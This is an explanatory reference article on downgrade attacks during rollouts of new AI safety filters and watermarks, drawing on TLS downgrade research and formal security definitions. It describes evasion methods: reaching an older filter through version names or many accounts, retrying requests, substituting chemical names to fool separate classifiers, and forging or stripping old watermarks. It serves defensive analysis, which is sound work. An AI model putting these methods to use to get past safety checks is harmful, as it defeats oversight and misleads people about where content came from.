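# Security of AI safety filters and watermarks while old and new versions run side by side

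## How old and new checks come to run together, and what a downgrade attack is

AI companies often replace the safety filters and watermarks they use with their models. A safety filter is a classifier, usually a machine-learning model itself, that decides whether to allow a request to an AI model or the model's answer. A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual pattern that a company puts in AI output so that someone can later test where the output came from. When a company introduces a new version of either check, the old one tends to stay in use for weeks or months, and possibly years for watermarks. A period in which two or more versions of a check are in use at once is called a mixed deployment. It can let an adversary carry out a downgrade attack, which makes a system use a weaker version or mode than it otherwise would.

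OpenAI's moderation service for software developers went through a period when old and new models were both available. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new model covers a category of harm that the previous models lacked, advice on how to commit wrongdoing, with "how to shoplift" as an example. The model only flags text, and the developer decides what happens next. If an application refuses every flagged request, it will refuse the shoplifting question when it uses the new model but let it through when it uses the old one, unless another category catches it. OpenAI released the new model on 26 September 2024. The shutdown date for the old ones in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, is 27 October 2025, about thirteen months later.

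Suppose a company replaces the watermark on its AI images because outsiders have learned to imitate it. A forger then puts the old mark on an offensive picture that the company's model never made. The company's checking service still recognises the old mark, since a great many older images carry it, and reports that the model made the picture. This case is hypothetical, but Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe both of its elements in *SynthID-Image*, their account of the watermark on Google's AI-generated images. They treat forgery as one of an attacker's two primary objectives, and they expect to keep detecting old marks after new ones arrive.

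### The parts of a check

Filters differ in what they read as well as in how strict they are. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers" judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could get the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, and the answer looked innocent on its own. The successor in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reads each answer together with the request that led to it, and in tests by human attackers this cut the number of successful attempts by more than half. An attacker who could still reach the older filter could exploit the weakness that the newer one fixed.

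A watermarking scheme has an encoder, which puts the watermark into content, and a detector, which scores content for one watermark version and key. In the notation of Gowal and colleagues, the encoder is a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a nearly identical image *f*(*x*). The detector, *g*, computes a score for any image and reports a watermark if the score exceeds a threshold, *κ*.

The key is a secret value that ties the two parts together. When a language model writes text, it often has several next words that would serve equally well, and normally a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a scheme in which the key and the few preceding words supply the randomness instead. The text reads the same, but whoever holds the key can test whether the word choices fit it. Anthropic compares this to a board game whose players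 take their dice rolls from the digits of pi, so the moves look random to anyone who doesn't know to compare them with pi. Short passages contain few choices between equally good words, so they give the detector little evidence.

Filters use thresholds too, and at any threshold a filter or detector makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter refuses, or an unmarked item that the detector reports as watermarked. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or unmarked items that are misclassified. A false negative is a harmful request that the filter passes, or a marked item that the detector misses. A stricter filter, or a detector that accepts fainter traces of a watermark, produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

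A test at Uber shows how large such a trade-off can be. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) gave a filter a list of permitted topics, then added a list of forbidden ones. With the second list, the share of messages wrongly approved fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share wrongly blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Watermark designers usually fix the false positive rate first, at a very low value, because far more unmarked than marked material may be checked. In their main experiments, Gowal and colleagues set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over severe alterations of the images, which would still mean about a thousand false matches in a million unmarked images. They also describe a way to limit both errors by letting the system abstain when the score fits neither the marked nor the unmarked examples well enough.

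The last part is the verifier, which takes the results of one or more checks and gives the final decision. It may be a few lines of code in a customer's application. With a single check the decision is trivial, but once there are two versions, somebody has to decide what the verifier should do when their results differ.

### Why versions overlap

A bad update to a filter can block large amounts of legitimate traffic, so companies introduce new versions in stages. At Uber, a new policy first runs in shadow mode, where it evaluates a sample of real traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Uber then enforces it on a limited scale, and finally everywhere. During shadow mode, an attacker gains nothing from the new version because only the old one decides. The system becomes exposed when limited enforcement begins, because the outcome of a request can then depend on which policy checks it.

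*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco system in which engineers never alter a filter after release. They add the new version next to the old one, and a router (software that chooses which model or version handles a request) directs each customer's traffic to one of them. Customers move to the new version gradually and can move back if something breaks. The design sets no limit on how many versions run at once.

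Updates also come quickly, and an old version's gaps can be specific. The security company Sangfor deployed a filter on 30 March 2026, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows it through six later versions, each trained on another kind of threat that the original had missed. An attacker who can still reach the original can use those six kinds of threat to get past it.

Old and new versions also overlap because customers who have built software around a model need time to replace it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. A safeguard specific to one model may stay in use as long as the model does. The older version can also have no safeguard at all. Anthropic committed to marking the text of Claude models launched from 2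 August 2026 onwards, and began adding the watermark to earlier models over the following months.

A company may offer the same model through its own apps, a programming interface and several cloud providers, and an update may not reach all of them on the same day. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its help page on marking that the watermark rollout on Amazon's Bedrock platform would be complete by 10 November. Until such a rollout is complete, text from the same model may be watermarked on one platform but not on another.

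Old and new watermarks also overlap because a company cannot recall images and texts that people have already published, whereas it can switch off an old filter whenever it chooses. Gowal and colleagues conclude that the encoder determines the version. They can update a detector at any time, but they must still be able to detect marked content already in circulation. They therefore expect to have several versions in production eventually, and they warn that one version may inherit another's vulnerabilities.

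Text watermarks have a similar problem. Some work on whole sentences and depend on an embedding model, which turns a sentence's meaning into numbers. As *ByteMark* (2026) points out, a provider can keep the old embedding model and give up better ones, or replace it and risk being unable to detect marks already in circulation. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends that providers record the key version, detector version and validity period of every configuration, so that they can check old content with the settings that produced it.

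Digital signatures offer a cleaner model for retiring a key. In the scheme of *Intent-Based Cryptographic API Design for Cryptographic Agility* (2026), an outgoing key version stops signing new data but still validates existing signatures, and each signature is stored with the number of the key version that made it. A picture copied from a website usually has no such number, so the verifier has to try the detectors one after another or rely on some other clue to the picture's age.

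### Three ways to combine versions

A system with two versions of a check may choose one of them for each item. Cisco's router works this way, and so does any service where the developer names the moderation model in the request. Security then depends on who controls the choice.

Another option is the both-pass rule, under which a request goes through only if the old and the new filter both allow it. Gowal and colleagues suggest a similar requirement against forged images: an image must carry the correct watermark and also match a stored numerical fingerprint of something the company's models generated. Those two checks are different methods, though, rather than two versions of the same one.

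Under the either-match rule, content counts as watermarked if any version's detector finds a match. Migration pushes watermark verifiers towards this rule because an image from last year carries only last year's mark. A verifier that required both marks would reject every older image along with the forgeries.

A rule that "all" or "any" checks must agree is ambiguous unless it says whether they are agreeing to allow a request or to refuse it. The both-pass rule allows a request only if both checks pass it, so an attacker has to get past both. In Anthropic's newer filter, a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only what it flags to a more accurate second stage. Both stages must therefore object before a request is refused, and a harmful request has to get past only one of them. In exchange, the system refuses very few harmless requests (0.05% in a month of traffic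 to one Claude model). How much each rule changes the error rates depends on how often the two checks fail on the same items.

### Weaker for whom

Which of two versions is stronger depends on the adversary's goal. Evading a filter succeeds when the filter lets the content through. Removal means altering watermarked content until the detector no longer finds the mark, so it succeeds when the detector gives a false negative. Forgery means making content carry a watermark that its supposed source did not put there, so it succeeds when the detector gives a false positive.

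| Adversary | Result needed | Version that is weaker for this purpose | Combination rule that helps the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter evader | Pass | The filter that misses more harmful requests | One filter's approval is enough |
| Watermark remover | No match | The version whose mark is easier to erase | Every detector must report a match |
| Watermark forger | Match | The version whose mark is easier to imitate | Any detector's match is enough |

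The two watermark rows involve a trade-off. If a company lowers a detector's threshold so that damaged marks still count, removal becomes harder but forgery becomes easier, so the update is a downgrade against forgers. The either-match rule has a similar effect, because it keeps old content detectable but lets a forger attack whichever version is easiest to imitate. Key separation, which gives each version its own secret key, protects the new watermark if the old key leaks, but it doesn't help a verifier that still gives full credit to the old mark.

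Whether watermark removal or forgery matters more depends on the deployment. Gowal and colleagues argue that once a company publishes its encoder or detector, removal becomes so easy that there is much less reason to defend against it, and forgery becomes the greater worry.

### Where a downgrade can happen

The term "downgrade attack" comes from network security. In the classic case, an attacker interferes with the messages two computers use to agree on a protocol, and they settle on a weaker one than the best they both support. Cryptographers have defined this formally. MITRE ATT&CK's *Downgrade Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, is broader and requires no negotiation. It includes running an outdated version that lacks newer security controls, such as an old release of Microsoft's PowerShell that does not log the scripts it executes. The broader sense suits AI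 services better, because users often name the model or version to call. An old filter's mistake is a downgrade attack only if the adversary caused the weaker version to be used and the check that would otherwise have applied would have given a result less favorable to the adversary.

The first opportunity for a downgrade is the choice of generating model, since a user who wants unmarked text can turn to a model or platform that the watermark has not reached. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists several older supported models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark when the user changes certain settings for how the model picks words. A detector cannot find a mark that the encoder never placed, so nothing done later at the verifier can repair this kind of downgrade.

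The second place is the choice of check. A router, a version name in a request or a label attached to a file can determine which filter or detector checks an item. An adversary who can influence any of these may be able to send the item to the version that suits them, while the stronger version works correctly on everyone else's traffic.

The third is the reading of the result. Even if every check runs correctly, the verifier or the person using it may still conclude too much from the outcome. Anthropic cautions that a detected mark indicates that Claude may have processed a text but does not settle who wrote it, since people also use Claude to proofread and translate. A missing mark does not show that a human wrote the text either, because the text may be too short, heavily edited, or older than the watermark. Similar care applies when two filters disagree. Pal and colleagues treat disagreement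 between a new policy and the active one as a reason to investigate, and count an error only after an independent judgement of the example. The forged picture described at the start succeeds at this last stage. The old detector correctly finds the old mark, and the mistake is to take that mark as proof that the company's model made the picture.

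## How cryptographers analyse downgrade attacks, and what carries over

Most of what cryptographers know about downgrade attacks comes from TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and its predecessor SSL. Before a browser and a server exchange any data, they carry out a handshake in which the browser lists the protocol versions and algorithms it supports, the server picks from the list, and the two compute secret keys for the session. Many servers keep weak options available so that old browsers can still connect. An attacker who can alter the handshake may be able to make a modern browser use one of these weak options.

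### Fifteen attacks on TLS

*What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) compares fifteen published attacks on TLS and on the applications that use it. In all of them, the attacker is an outsider on the network between two parties who can read, change, drop or add messages. The paper's taxonomy classifies each attack by its element, vulnerability, method and damage.

The element is what the attacker downgrades, which can be an algorithm, the protocol version, or the whole layer of encryption. In email, for example, an attacker can remove the whole layer. Two mail servers start communicating unencrypted, and one may then offer to switch to TLS. If an attacker corrupts that offer, many servers continue without encryption. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite an internet survey that found signs of this corruption at more than 41,000 mail servers.

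The vulnerability that lets the attack work can be a programming error, a mistake in the protocol's design, or a fault in the trust model, meaning how the protocol relies on keys, certificates and trusted parties. The method is to modify, drop or inject messages. The damage counts as "broken" if the attacker defeats one of the main guarantees of TLS (secrecy, authentication or integrity), and as "weakened" if the parties only end up with a less preferred option that nobody has broken yet.

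| Attack | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 3.0 version rollback | Version | Design | Modification | Broken |
| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation | Modification | Broken |
| Forward secrecy rollback | Algorithm | Implementation | Dropping | Weakened |
| DROWN | Algorithm | Trust model | Modification | Broken |
| Encrypted to unencrypted email | Layer | Design | Modification | Broken |
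| Retry attack on a draft of TLS 1.3 | Algorithm | Design | Injection | Weakened |

Thirteen of the fifteen attacks fall under "broken". That count may overstate the danger, because nine of the fifteen had no working implementation, and for those Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly assumed the worst case.

An attacker can force a downgrade just by dropping messages, as the POODLE attack showed. Some browsers used to retry with an older protocol version whenever a connection failed. The attacker made connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, whose encryption has a flaw that exposes data such as login cookies. A company that sends requests to its old safety filter whenever the new one times out would create a similar weakness if a requester can cause the timeouts.

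### A definition of downgrade security

A list of past attacks can't show that a protocol will resist new ones. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines downgrade security mathematically and uses the definition to analyse TLS and three other protocols.

Each party starts with a configuration, cfg, which contains its role, the options it accepts and the public keys it uses to recognise its partner. The handshake ends in a mode, which consists of the algorithms, parameters and identities the parties have agreed on. The function Nego takes two configurations and returns the mode the parties should reach when nobody interferes. The predicate DP, for "downgrade protection", is true for pairs of configurations for which the analyst expects protection.

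One party's run through the handshake is a session, *π*. Two sessions are partners if they have opposite roles and the same unique identifier, which in TLS is a pair of random numbers, one from each side. A session *π* counts as downgraded when

- *π* has completed,
- it has a partner *π′* for which DP(*π*.cfg, *π′*.cfg) is true, and
- *π*.mode ≠ Nego(*π*.cfg, *π′*.cfg), with the configurations in the order of their roles.

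The adversary may start sessions and read, change or withhold every message between them. Its advantage is the probability that at least one session counts as downgraded when the adversary stops. In a fuller version, the adversary also wins if two partners have both recorded a value for some chosen variable, such as the mode, and the values differ. A protocol is secure in this sense if the advantage is negligible for every adversary with realistic computing power.

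This definition counts any departure from Nego as a downgrade, even one to a mode that nobody can break. It doesn't rank modes by strength, so Nego alone determines which mode the parties should use.

DP sets out the conditions for protection. It depends only on the configurations and on whether the long-term keys are honest, because the adversary may influence everything that happens during the negotiation. In SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers, a party is protected whatever its partner's configuration, provided it insists on authenticating the partner, accepts only honest keys and uses only strong signature algorithms. A TLS 1.2 browser has no such protection when it connects to a server that supports weak key-exchange settings. If both parties enable a mode that gives no security at all, cryptography cannot stop an attacker from forcing them into it.

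Bhargavan and colleagues also prove that weak modes can stay enabled but unused without harming authentication, under certain conditions. The protocol must be downgrade secure for a set of configurations that would never produce those modes without interference, and its sessions must reliably find their true partners. An administrator can therefore deal with a broken mode by disabling the configurations that lead to it, even if some partners still support the mode.

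This assumes that software follows its own configuration, a property called negotiation correctness. The FREAK attack worked because some browsers lacked this property. They accepted "export-grade" keys from servers, which are weak by design because of old US export rules, even though they had not offered export-grade encryption.

### SIGMA-N, a protocol that signs the wrong thing

Bhargavan and colleagues illustrate the definition with SIGMA-N, a small protocol they made by adding a naive negotiation step to an established one, SIGMA. SIGMA-N uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a mathematical group with a starting element *g*. Alice picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, and Bob picks his own secret number *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Each can then compute *g*ˣʸ, from which they derive their keys. An eavesdropper sees *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ but cannot work out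 *x* or *y* if the group is strong.

Alice first sends a list of the groups she supports. Bob replies with the group he chose and *g*ʸ. Alice then sends her name, *g*ˣ and a signature over the chosen group and both public values. She adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only someone with the new key can compute. Bob finishes by sending his own matching signature and MAC.

Suppose Alice and Bob both support a strong group and a weak one, and prefer the strong one. An attacker between them deletes the strong group from Alice's list. Bob sees only the weak group and chooses it, and Alice accepts because she offered it. Every signature is genuine and verifies, since Alice and Bob agree about which group Bob chose. The attacker then works out *y* from *g*ʸ, which is feasible in a weak group, and computes the keys.

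The signatures cover Bob's choice but not Alice's list, so neither party can notice that the list Bob received differs from the one Alice sent. Under the definition, Nego returns the strong group for these two configurations, but both sessions record the weak one. To fix this, Alice must sign her proposal, and Bob must sign both the proposal and his choice.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines Nego, even when the protocol and the attacker's options stay the same. If Nego returns the one group that both parties prefer, DP can hold only for parties that have at most one group in common, because the attack is possible with two or more. If Nego returns the set of all groups that both accept, SIGMA-N is downgrade secure, provided the public keys are honest. The difficult part of adapting the definition to AI checks is making the same decision about what counts as the right outcome.

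### Three ways to protect a negotiation

Bhargavan and colleagues found three patterns of protection in deployed protocols.

In SSH, both sides sign all the messages that determine the mode, using long-term keys that exist before the session begins. A weak choice of encryption cannot undermine those signatures, so they protect the negotiation even if the attacker could break the mode it wants the two sides to use, provided the signature algorithms are strong.

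TLS up to version 1.2 leaves the negotiation mostly unprotected and authenticates it afterwards, using the session keys to compute a MAC over the whole exchange. But those keys depend on the negotiated mode, which an attacker may have weakened. In the Logjam attack, the attacker gets the server to choose an export-grade group, recovers the session's secret before the handshake ends, and forges the final MACs. The server's signature doesn't prevent this, because it covers the group but not the name of the chosen set of algorithms. A browser that accepts unfamiliar groups therefore treats the exchange as ordinary Diffie–Hellman.

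**Allowing only listed modes.** A party can refuse every mode that is not on an approved list. Bhargavan and colleagues prove that this prevents downgrades if the protocol authenticates everything that influences the mode, in every mode that the party's configuration could lead to. But the list has to be precise. TLS False Start, a Google proposal that lets a browser send data before the handshake is finished, allows this only with approved sets of algorithms. The browser checks the name of the set but not the strength of the key, so a Logjam attacker can break the key later instead of during the handshake.

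An old protocol version can undo improvements in a new one, as happened during the design of TLS 1.3. In draft 10, the server's signature covered the full exchange, which stopped most of the known attacks on the choice of algorithms. But browsers and servers were still going to support TLS 1.2, so an attacker could make them use that version and carry out the old attacks there. Bhargavan and colleagues designed a fix with the TLS working group, and it went into draft 11. The server puts its highest supported version into the random number it sends in every handshake, and it signs that number even in older versions. A browser using TLS 1.2 can therefore tell, from a message the attacker cannot forge, that the server also supports 1.3.

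Such additions can create new weaknesses. In an earlier defence, browsers put the number of their newest version in an encrypted part of the handshake so that the server could compare it with the version they had requested without encryption. Many servers revealed whether the two matched, and attackers could use those responses to help decrypt traffic.

### The same problem in the move to quantum-safe encryption

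Encryption itself is now in a mixed deployment, because large quantum computers would break the older key-exchange methods and the replacements are still young. Many systems run an old and a new method together and mix both secrets into one key, which stays safe as long as either method holds. The formula that mixes them is called a combiner. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment*, compare two of them:

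- plain: *K* = KDF(*K*new ‖ *K*old)
- bound: *K* = KDF(*ℓ* ‖ *K*new ‖ *K*old ‖ *H*(*τ*))

Here KDF is a function that derives keys, ‖ joins two strings, *ℓ* is a fixed label, and *H*(*τ*) is a short digest of *τ*, all the handshake messages as one party saw them. Suppose an attacker deletes the new method from both parties' lists. With the plain combiner, both parties derive the same key from the old method alone, and neither notices. With the bound combiner, they derive different keys because they saw different messages. The initiator's check of the responder's MAC then fails and the connection ends.

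Gupta and Rana prove that the attack on the plain combiner always succeeds. Against the bound combiner, the attacker's advantage is at most *q*/2ⁿ plus the chance of forging a MAC, where *q* is the number of digests the attacker can try and *n* is the digest's length in bits. For a 256-bit digest, they put the first term below 2⁻¹⁹⁰. In 2,000 trials, the plain version was open to a silent downgrade every time, and the bound version stopped every time. The mathematics already makes both outcomes nearly certain, so the trials mainly test the software. In a model of a small processor, the extra digest adds 11.8% to the computation and 1.5% to the total energy, but nothing to the messages.

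The proof assumes two honest parties and an attacker who cannot break either method. The second assumption matters because everything in *τ* is sent unencrypted, so an attacker who could break the old method during the handshake could compute the key and forge the MAC, much as in Logjam. The binding therefore helps against someone who records traffic now to decrypt it years later, but would fail against someone who already has a suitable quantum computer, unless separate signatures protect the exchange. An attacker can also still force the connection to fail, which denies service without downgrading the connection. Gupta and Rana add that TLS 1.3 already authenticates its negotiation, so the bound combiner is needed mainly in simpler, custom-built protocols.

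### Why an old version can harm people who never use it

In the attacks described so far, the victim ends up using the weak mode. An old version can also do damage while everyone involved uses the new one, if the two share a secret key. Jager, Paterson and Somorovsky call this a backwards compatibility attack in *One Bad Apple*. In an early example they cite, an attacker tricked a GSM mobile phone into using a weak encryption algorithm and extracted the key. A stronger algorithm used the same key, so the attacker could then decrypt traffic that the stronger one had protected.

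Their own main example is XML Encryption, a standard for encrypting structured documents. The standard originally used a method called CBC, which turned out to be vulnerable to attackers who send altered documents to the recipient and learn from the error messages. The standard then added a safer method, GCM, but still required software to support CBC. An attacker can change the field in each document that names the method, so that the recipient applies the CBC procedure to a document encrypted with GCM. The recipient's reactions then let the attacker test guesses about the contents. In the general form of the attack, testing one guess takes between 224 and 2,048 altered documents. Jager and colleagues reduced this to two by exploiting details of the target software.

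In an ordinary version rollback, either party can prevent the attack by refusing weak modes. Here the sender cannot prevent it, because the attack only needs a recipient who still processes the old format. Using separate keys for each method prevents the attack, as does deriving a different key for each by including the method's name in the derivation. Jager and colleagues found that developers sometimes overlook this or want to avoid even the small effort it takes. Separating public keys is harder still, because the usual certificate format has no compulsory field specifying which algorithms a key is for.

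*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed how widespread the problem was. SSLv2, from 1995, was broken almost at once, and most browsers had dropped it by the 2010s, but many operators left it running on their servers. According to the conference slides of Aviram and colleagues, people considered this acceptable, especially for email, because they thought SSLv2 was at least better than no encryption. The attack used a server that still supported SSLv2 to decrypt TLS connections to a modern server with the same key, even though the victim's browser never used SSLv2. The attacker had to record about 1,000 handshakes that used the common RSA method, make 40,000 connections to the old server, and rent $440 of computing power for under eight hours.

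Aviram and colleagues scanned 36 million secure web servers and found that 6 million (17%) supported SSLv2, but 11.5 million (33%) were vulnerable. At least 5.5 million were therefore vulnerable only because their key was also used elsewhere, for instance on a mail server. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, 22% were vulnerable. A faster variant of the attack, which exploits programming errors in a widely used software library, takes less than a minute and worked against 26% of all servers scanned. These figures describe the web in 2016.

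The slower variant does not count as a downgrade under the definition of Bhargavan and colleagues, because the browser and the modern server complete the mode that Nego prescribes. An engineer who checked only that every connection used the right version would have found nothing wrong. The same kind of check could miss a similar attack on two watermark versions without key separation.

### Safety filters: the requester is the adversary

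In TLS, both ends of the connection want the strongest mode they share, and the attacker is a third party. The same is true of some AI services, such as when a developer requests a provider's new moderation model and someone on the network tries to swap in the old one. The developer and the provider are both honest, and TLS already protects the message between them.

Usually, though, the adversary is the person who sends the request. A signature proves who sent a request and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show whether the request is harmful. A user who wants forbidden instructions can truthfully sign the request for them. Signing the negotiation, the best protection in TLS, is therefore of little use here.

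The definition also fails here. Suppose a requester's software supports only the old filter, and the service respects that. Nego takes both parties' configurations as inputs, so it returns the old filter, and the session ends in the prescribed mode. By the original definition, no downgrade has taken place, even though the adversary obtained the old filter by asking for it.

The adapted definition that follows is this reference's own. Let *s* stand for the facts that the provider establishes for itself, such as the model in use and the stage of the rollout. Let *r* stand for everything the requester sends, including any version name. A policy *P*(*s*) names the filter, or combination of filters, that should judge the request, and *C*(*s*, *r*) is the one that actually judges it. The adversary wins if it sends a harmful request *r* such that

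- *C*(*s*, *r*) differs from *P*(*s*),
- the filter *C*(*s*, *r*) allows the request, and
- the filter *P*(*s*) would have refused it.

The advantage is the probability of at least one such win within a fixed number of attempts. *P* replaces Nego but does not take the requester's configuration as an input. The comparison is request by request because a new filter can be stricter than the old one on most subjects and laxer on a few.

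A provider can reduce this advantage to zero without any cryptography by making *C* depend on *s* alone and following its own policy. The same reasoning applies when a developer's application calls a moderation model by name. The application should set the name and never copy it from anything the end user supplies. The approved list transfers most easily of the three TLS patterns, because a service can refuse to run any filter version that is no longer on the list.

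DP becomes the condition that the requester cannot influence *s*, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a company has moved a random 90% of its accounts to a new filter. A person with one account must use the filter assigned to it. Someone who opens 20 accounts has an 88% chance of having at least one still on the old filter, and can then send every harmful request from that account. Each request goes to the filter that the policy prescribes for its account, so the three conditions above never hold. But the requester has chosen *s* by choosing the account, so the policy offers no protection.

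Downgrade security for a filter means only that an attacker gains nothing because the old version exists. Even if the system always chooses the right filter, that filter still makes its own mistakes.

### Watermarks: there is no negotiation

A watermark verifier often has to infer the version from the file alone, and the adversary may have made or altered that file. The verifier is not communicating with another party that could sign a list of supported versions.

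XML Encryption is the closest parallel in cryptography, because the recipient also reads the name of the method from a document that an attacker can change. Unlike an encrypted document, however, a forged picture does not come from an honest party. The original definition protects only sessions that have a partner, so it would not cover forgery.

An adapted definition, again this reference's own, needs one part for each kind of attack. Let *o*(*x*) be the watermark version that the company's encoder put into a file *x*, or "none" if the file did not come from the company. The adversary submits *x* to a verifier that supports several versions.

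- In a forgery by downgrade, *o*(*x*) is "none", the newest detector finds no match, and the verifier still reports a watermark because of an older version.
- In a removal by downgrade, *o*(*x*) is some version *v*, the detector for *v* would still find the mark, and the verifier reports no watermark because it relied on a different detector.

In each case, the adversary's advantage is the probability of producing such a file. Removal by downgrade is possible when the verifier uses a clue, such as a date in the file's metadata, to choose a single detector, because the adversary can edit the date while leaving the mark intact. The either-match rule prevents this but still allows forgery by downgrade.

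No rule for reading the file can fully fix this. Suppose a verifier looks only at the file and accepts a share *t* of genuine old images, and forgers imitate the old mark so well that the acceptance rates for genuine and forged images differ by at most *δ*. The verifier then accepts at least *t* − *δ* of the forgeries, which is 93% when *t* = 95% and *δ* = 2%. To reject more forgeries, it would have to reject more genuine images. Bhargavan and colleagues regard a similar case, in which two TLS parties have both enabled a mode with no security, as beyond cryptographic repair. The verifier must either use evidence that the adversary cannot alter, such as the company's record of what its models generated, or draw a weaker conclusion from an old mark than from a new one.

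An attacker's chance of succeeding by luck can also be far smaller in cryptography than in watermark detection. Gupta and Rana can bound one term of an attacker's advantage below 2⁻¹⁹⁰ because it depends on the size of a digest, and at that level repeated attempts make no practical difference. If a watermark detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who submits 1,000 unrelated, unmarked images has about a 63% chance of at least one accidental match, even with no skill at forgery.

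## What running two checks does to error rates

Suppose a company is introducing a new safety filter and still sends 5% of requests, picked at random, to the old one. One particular harmful request always gets past the old filter and never gets past the new one. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, but the attacker can send the request again. If each attempt is an independent draw, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

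1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 92% for *n* = 50. The attacker has a better than even chance after 14 attempts, and the average wait for a success is 20.

If the old filter's share shrinks, the attacker can compensate by trying more often. At a 1% share, 50 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 255 attempts bring that chance back to 92%. Limiting refusals works better. If the company closes an account after three refusals, the attacker has a 14% chance of success per account at a 5% share (1 − 0.95³).

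### One filter per account

The company can instead assign each account to one filter for the whole rollout. An attacker with a single account then has a 5% chance of being on the old filter, and repeating the request doesn't improve that chance. The average number of successes in 50 attempts is 2.5, the same as when assigning each request at random. But nearly every attacker gets a few harmful answers under random assignment of requests, while under fixed assignment one attacker in twenty gets all 50 and the rest get none.

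An attacker with many accounts can get around fixed assignment, because one account on the old filter is enough. If the company assigns each account independently, with a 5% chance of the old filter, someone with *m* accounts has at least one on the old filter with probability 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 92% for 50 accounts. If the company instead draws a filter for each request, an attacker who wants 100 harmful answers needs about 2,000 attempts. Under fixed assignment, the same attacker needs only about 119, testing about 20 accounts with one request each and sending the other 99 from the account that worked. Fixed assignment is therefore the better choice only when attackers can't easily get more accounts.

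A company could also choose the filter based on the text of the request, so that an exact repeat always gets the same verdict. But an attacker could then reword the request for another chance at a different filter.

### Making every request pass both filters

Under the both-pass rule, the request in this example never succeeds, because the new filter always refuses it. The price is more refusals of harmless requests. If each filter refuses 0.5% of them, the combined rate is

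0.5% + 0.5% − (share that both refuse).

If each filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, a service that requires requests to pass both will wrongly refuse between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how many mistakes the filters share. If their mistakes were independent, the rate would be 0.9975%. For a service with ten million harmless requests a day, the range is 50,000 to 100,000 wrong refusals. Sending each request to one filter at random would wrongly refuse 0.5% regardless of the overlap. Two filters trained on similar data probably share many of their mistakes, which would keep the rate for requiring both near 0.5%, but a company has to measure this on its own traffic.

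For harmful requests, shared mistakes instead raise the combined error rate. Suppose the old filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the new one misses 4%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same request 0.4% of the time. If the old filter also misses every request that the new one misses, this rises to 4%. The 0.4% figure is optimistic in any case, because an attacker searches for requests that get past both filters.

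Instead of using the both-pass rule, the company could run only the new filter, with a threshold strict enough to produce the same number of wrong refusals. The old filter is worth keeping as a second check only if it catches harmful requests that the stricter new filter would miss.

### When mixing classifiers at random helps

There is a theoretical case for random routing, although it looks purely harmful in the calculation above. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers under attack by people who alter each picture very slightly so that it is mislabelled. They model this as a game between a defender, who picks a classifier, and an attacker, who picks the alterations and incurs a small penalty for making them. They prove that no single classifier is the best defence against every attack,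 and that a suitable random mixture has a lower error rate under attack than any given single classifier.

The proof starts with a classifier *h*₁ and the best attack on it. The defender uses *h*₁ with probability *α* and otherwise uses *h*₂, the best classifier for images altered by that attack. An alteration that fools one classifier tends to fail against the other. The result requires *α* to lie between max(*λ*, 1 − *λ*) and 1, where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the attacker's penalty. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later showed that if both sides may randomise, the game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy.

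Pinot and colleagues give a small example in which eight attacks succeed against an ordinary classifier. Retraining it on attacked examples, the standard defence, reduces the number to seven. With an even mixture, two of the original attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

Their experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier with the standard defence. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a flaw in this kind of test. The attack was designed to increase the average loss of the two classifiers, and the resulting image might fool neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works through the classifiers one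 at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. In one of their tests, a mixture built by the same method scored 61.1% under the old kind of attack but 40.7% under the new one, which was lower than the single classifier's 45.7%.

The same two researchers then worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. In Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, the risk of a classifier is the share of inputs on which an attacker can make it err, using any alteration from a fixed set. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the two risks. Let *d* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same alteration. If

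*d* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|,

the best mixture uses each classifier half the time, and its risk is ½(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *d*). Otherwise, the better classifier alone is at least as good as any mixture.

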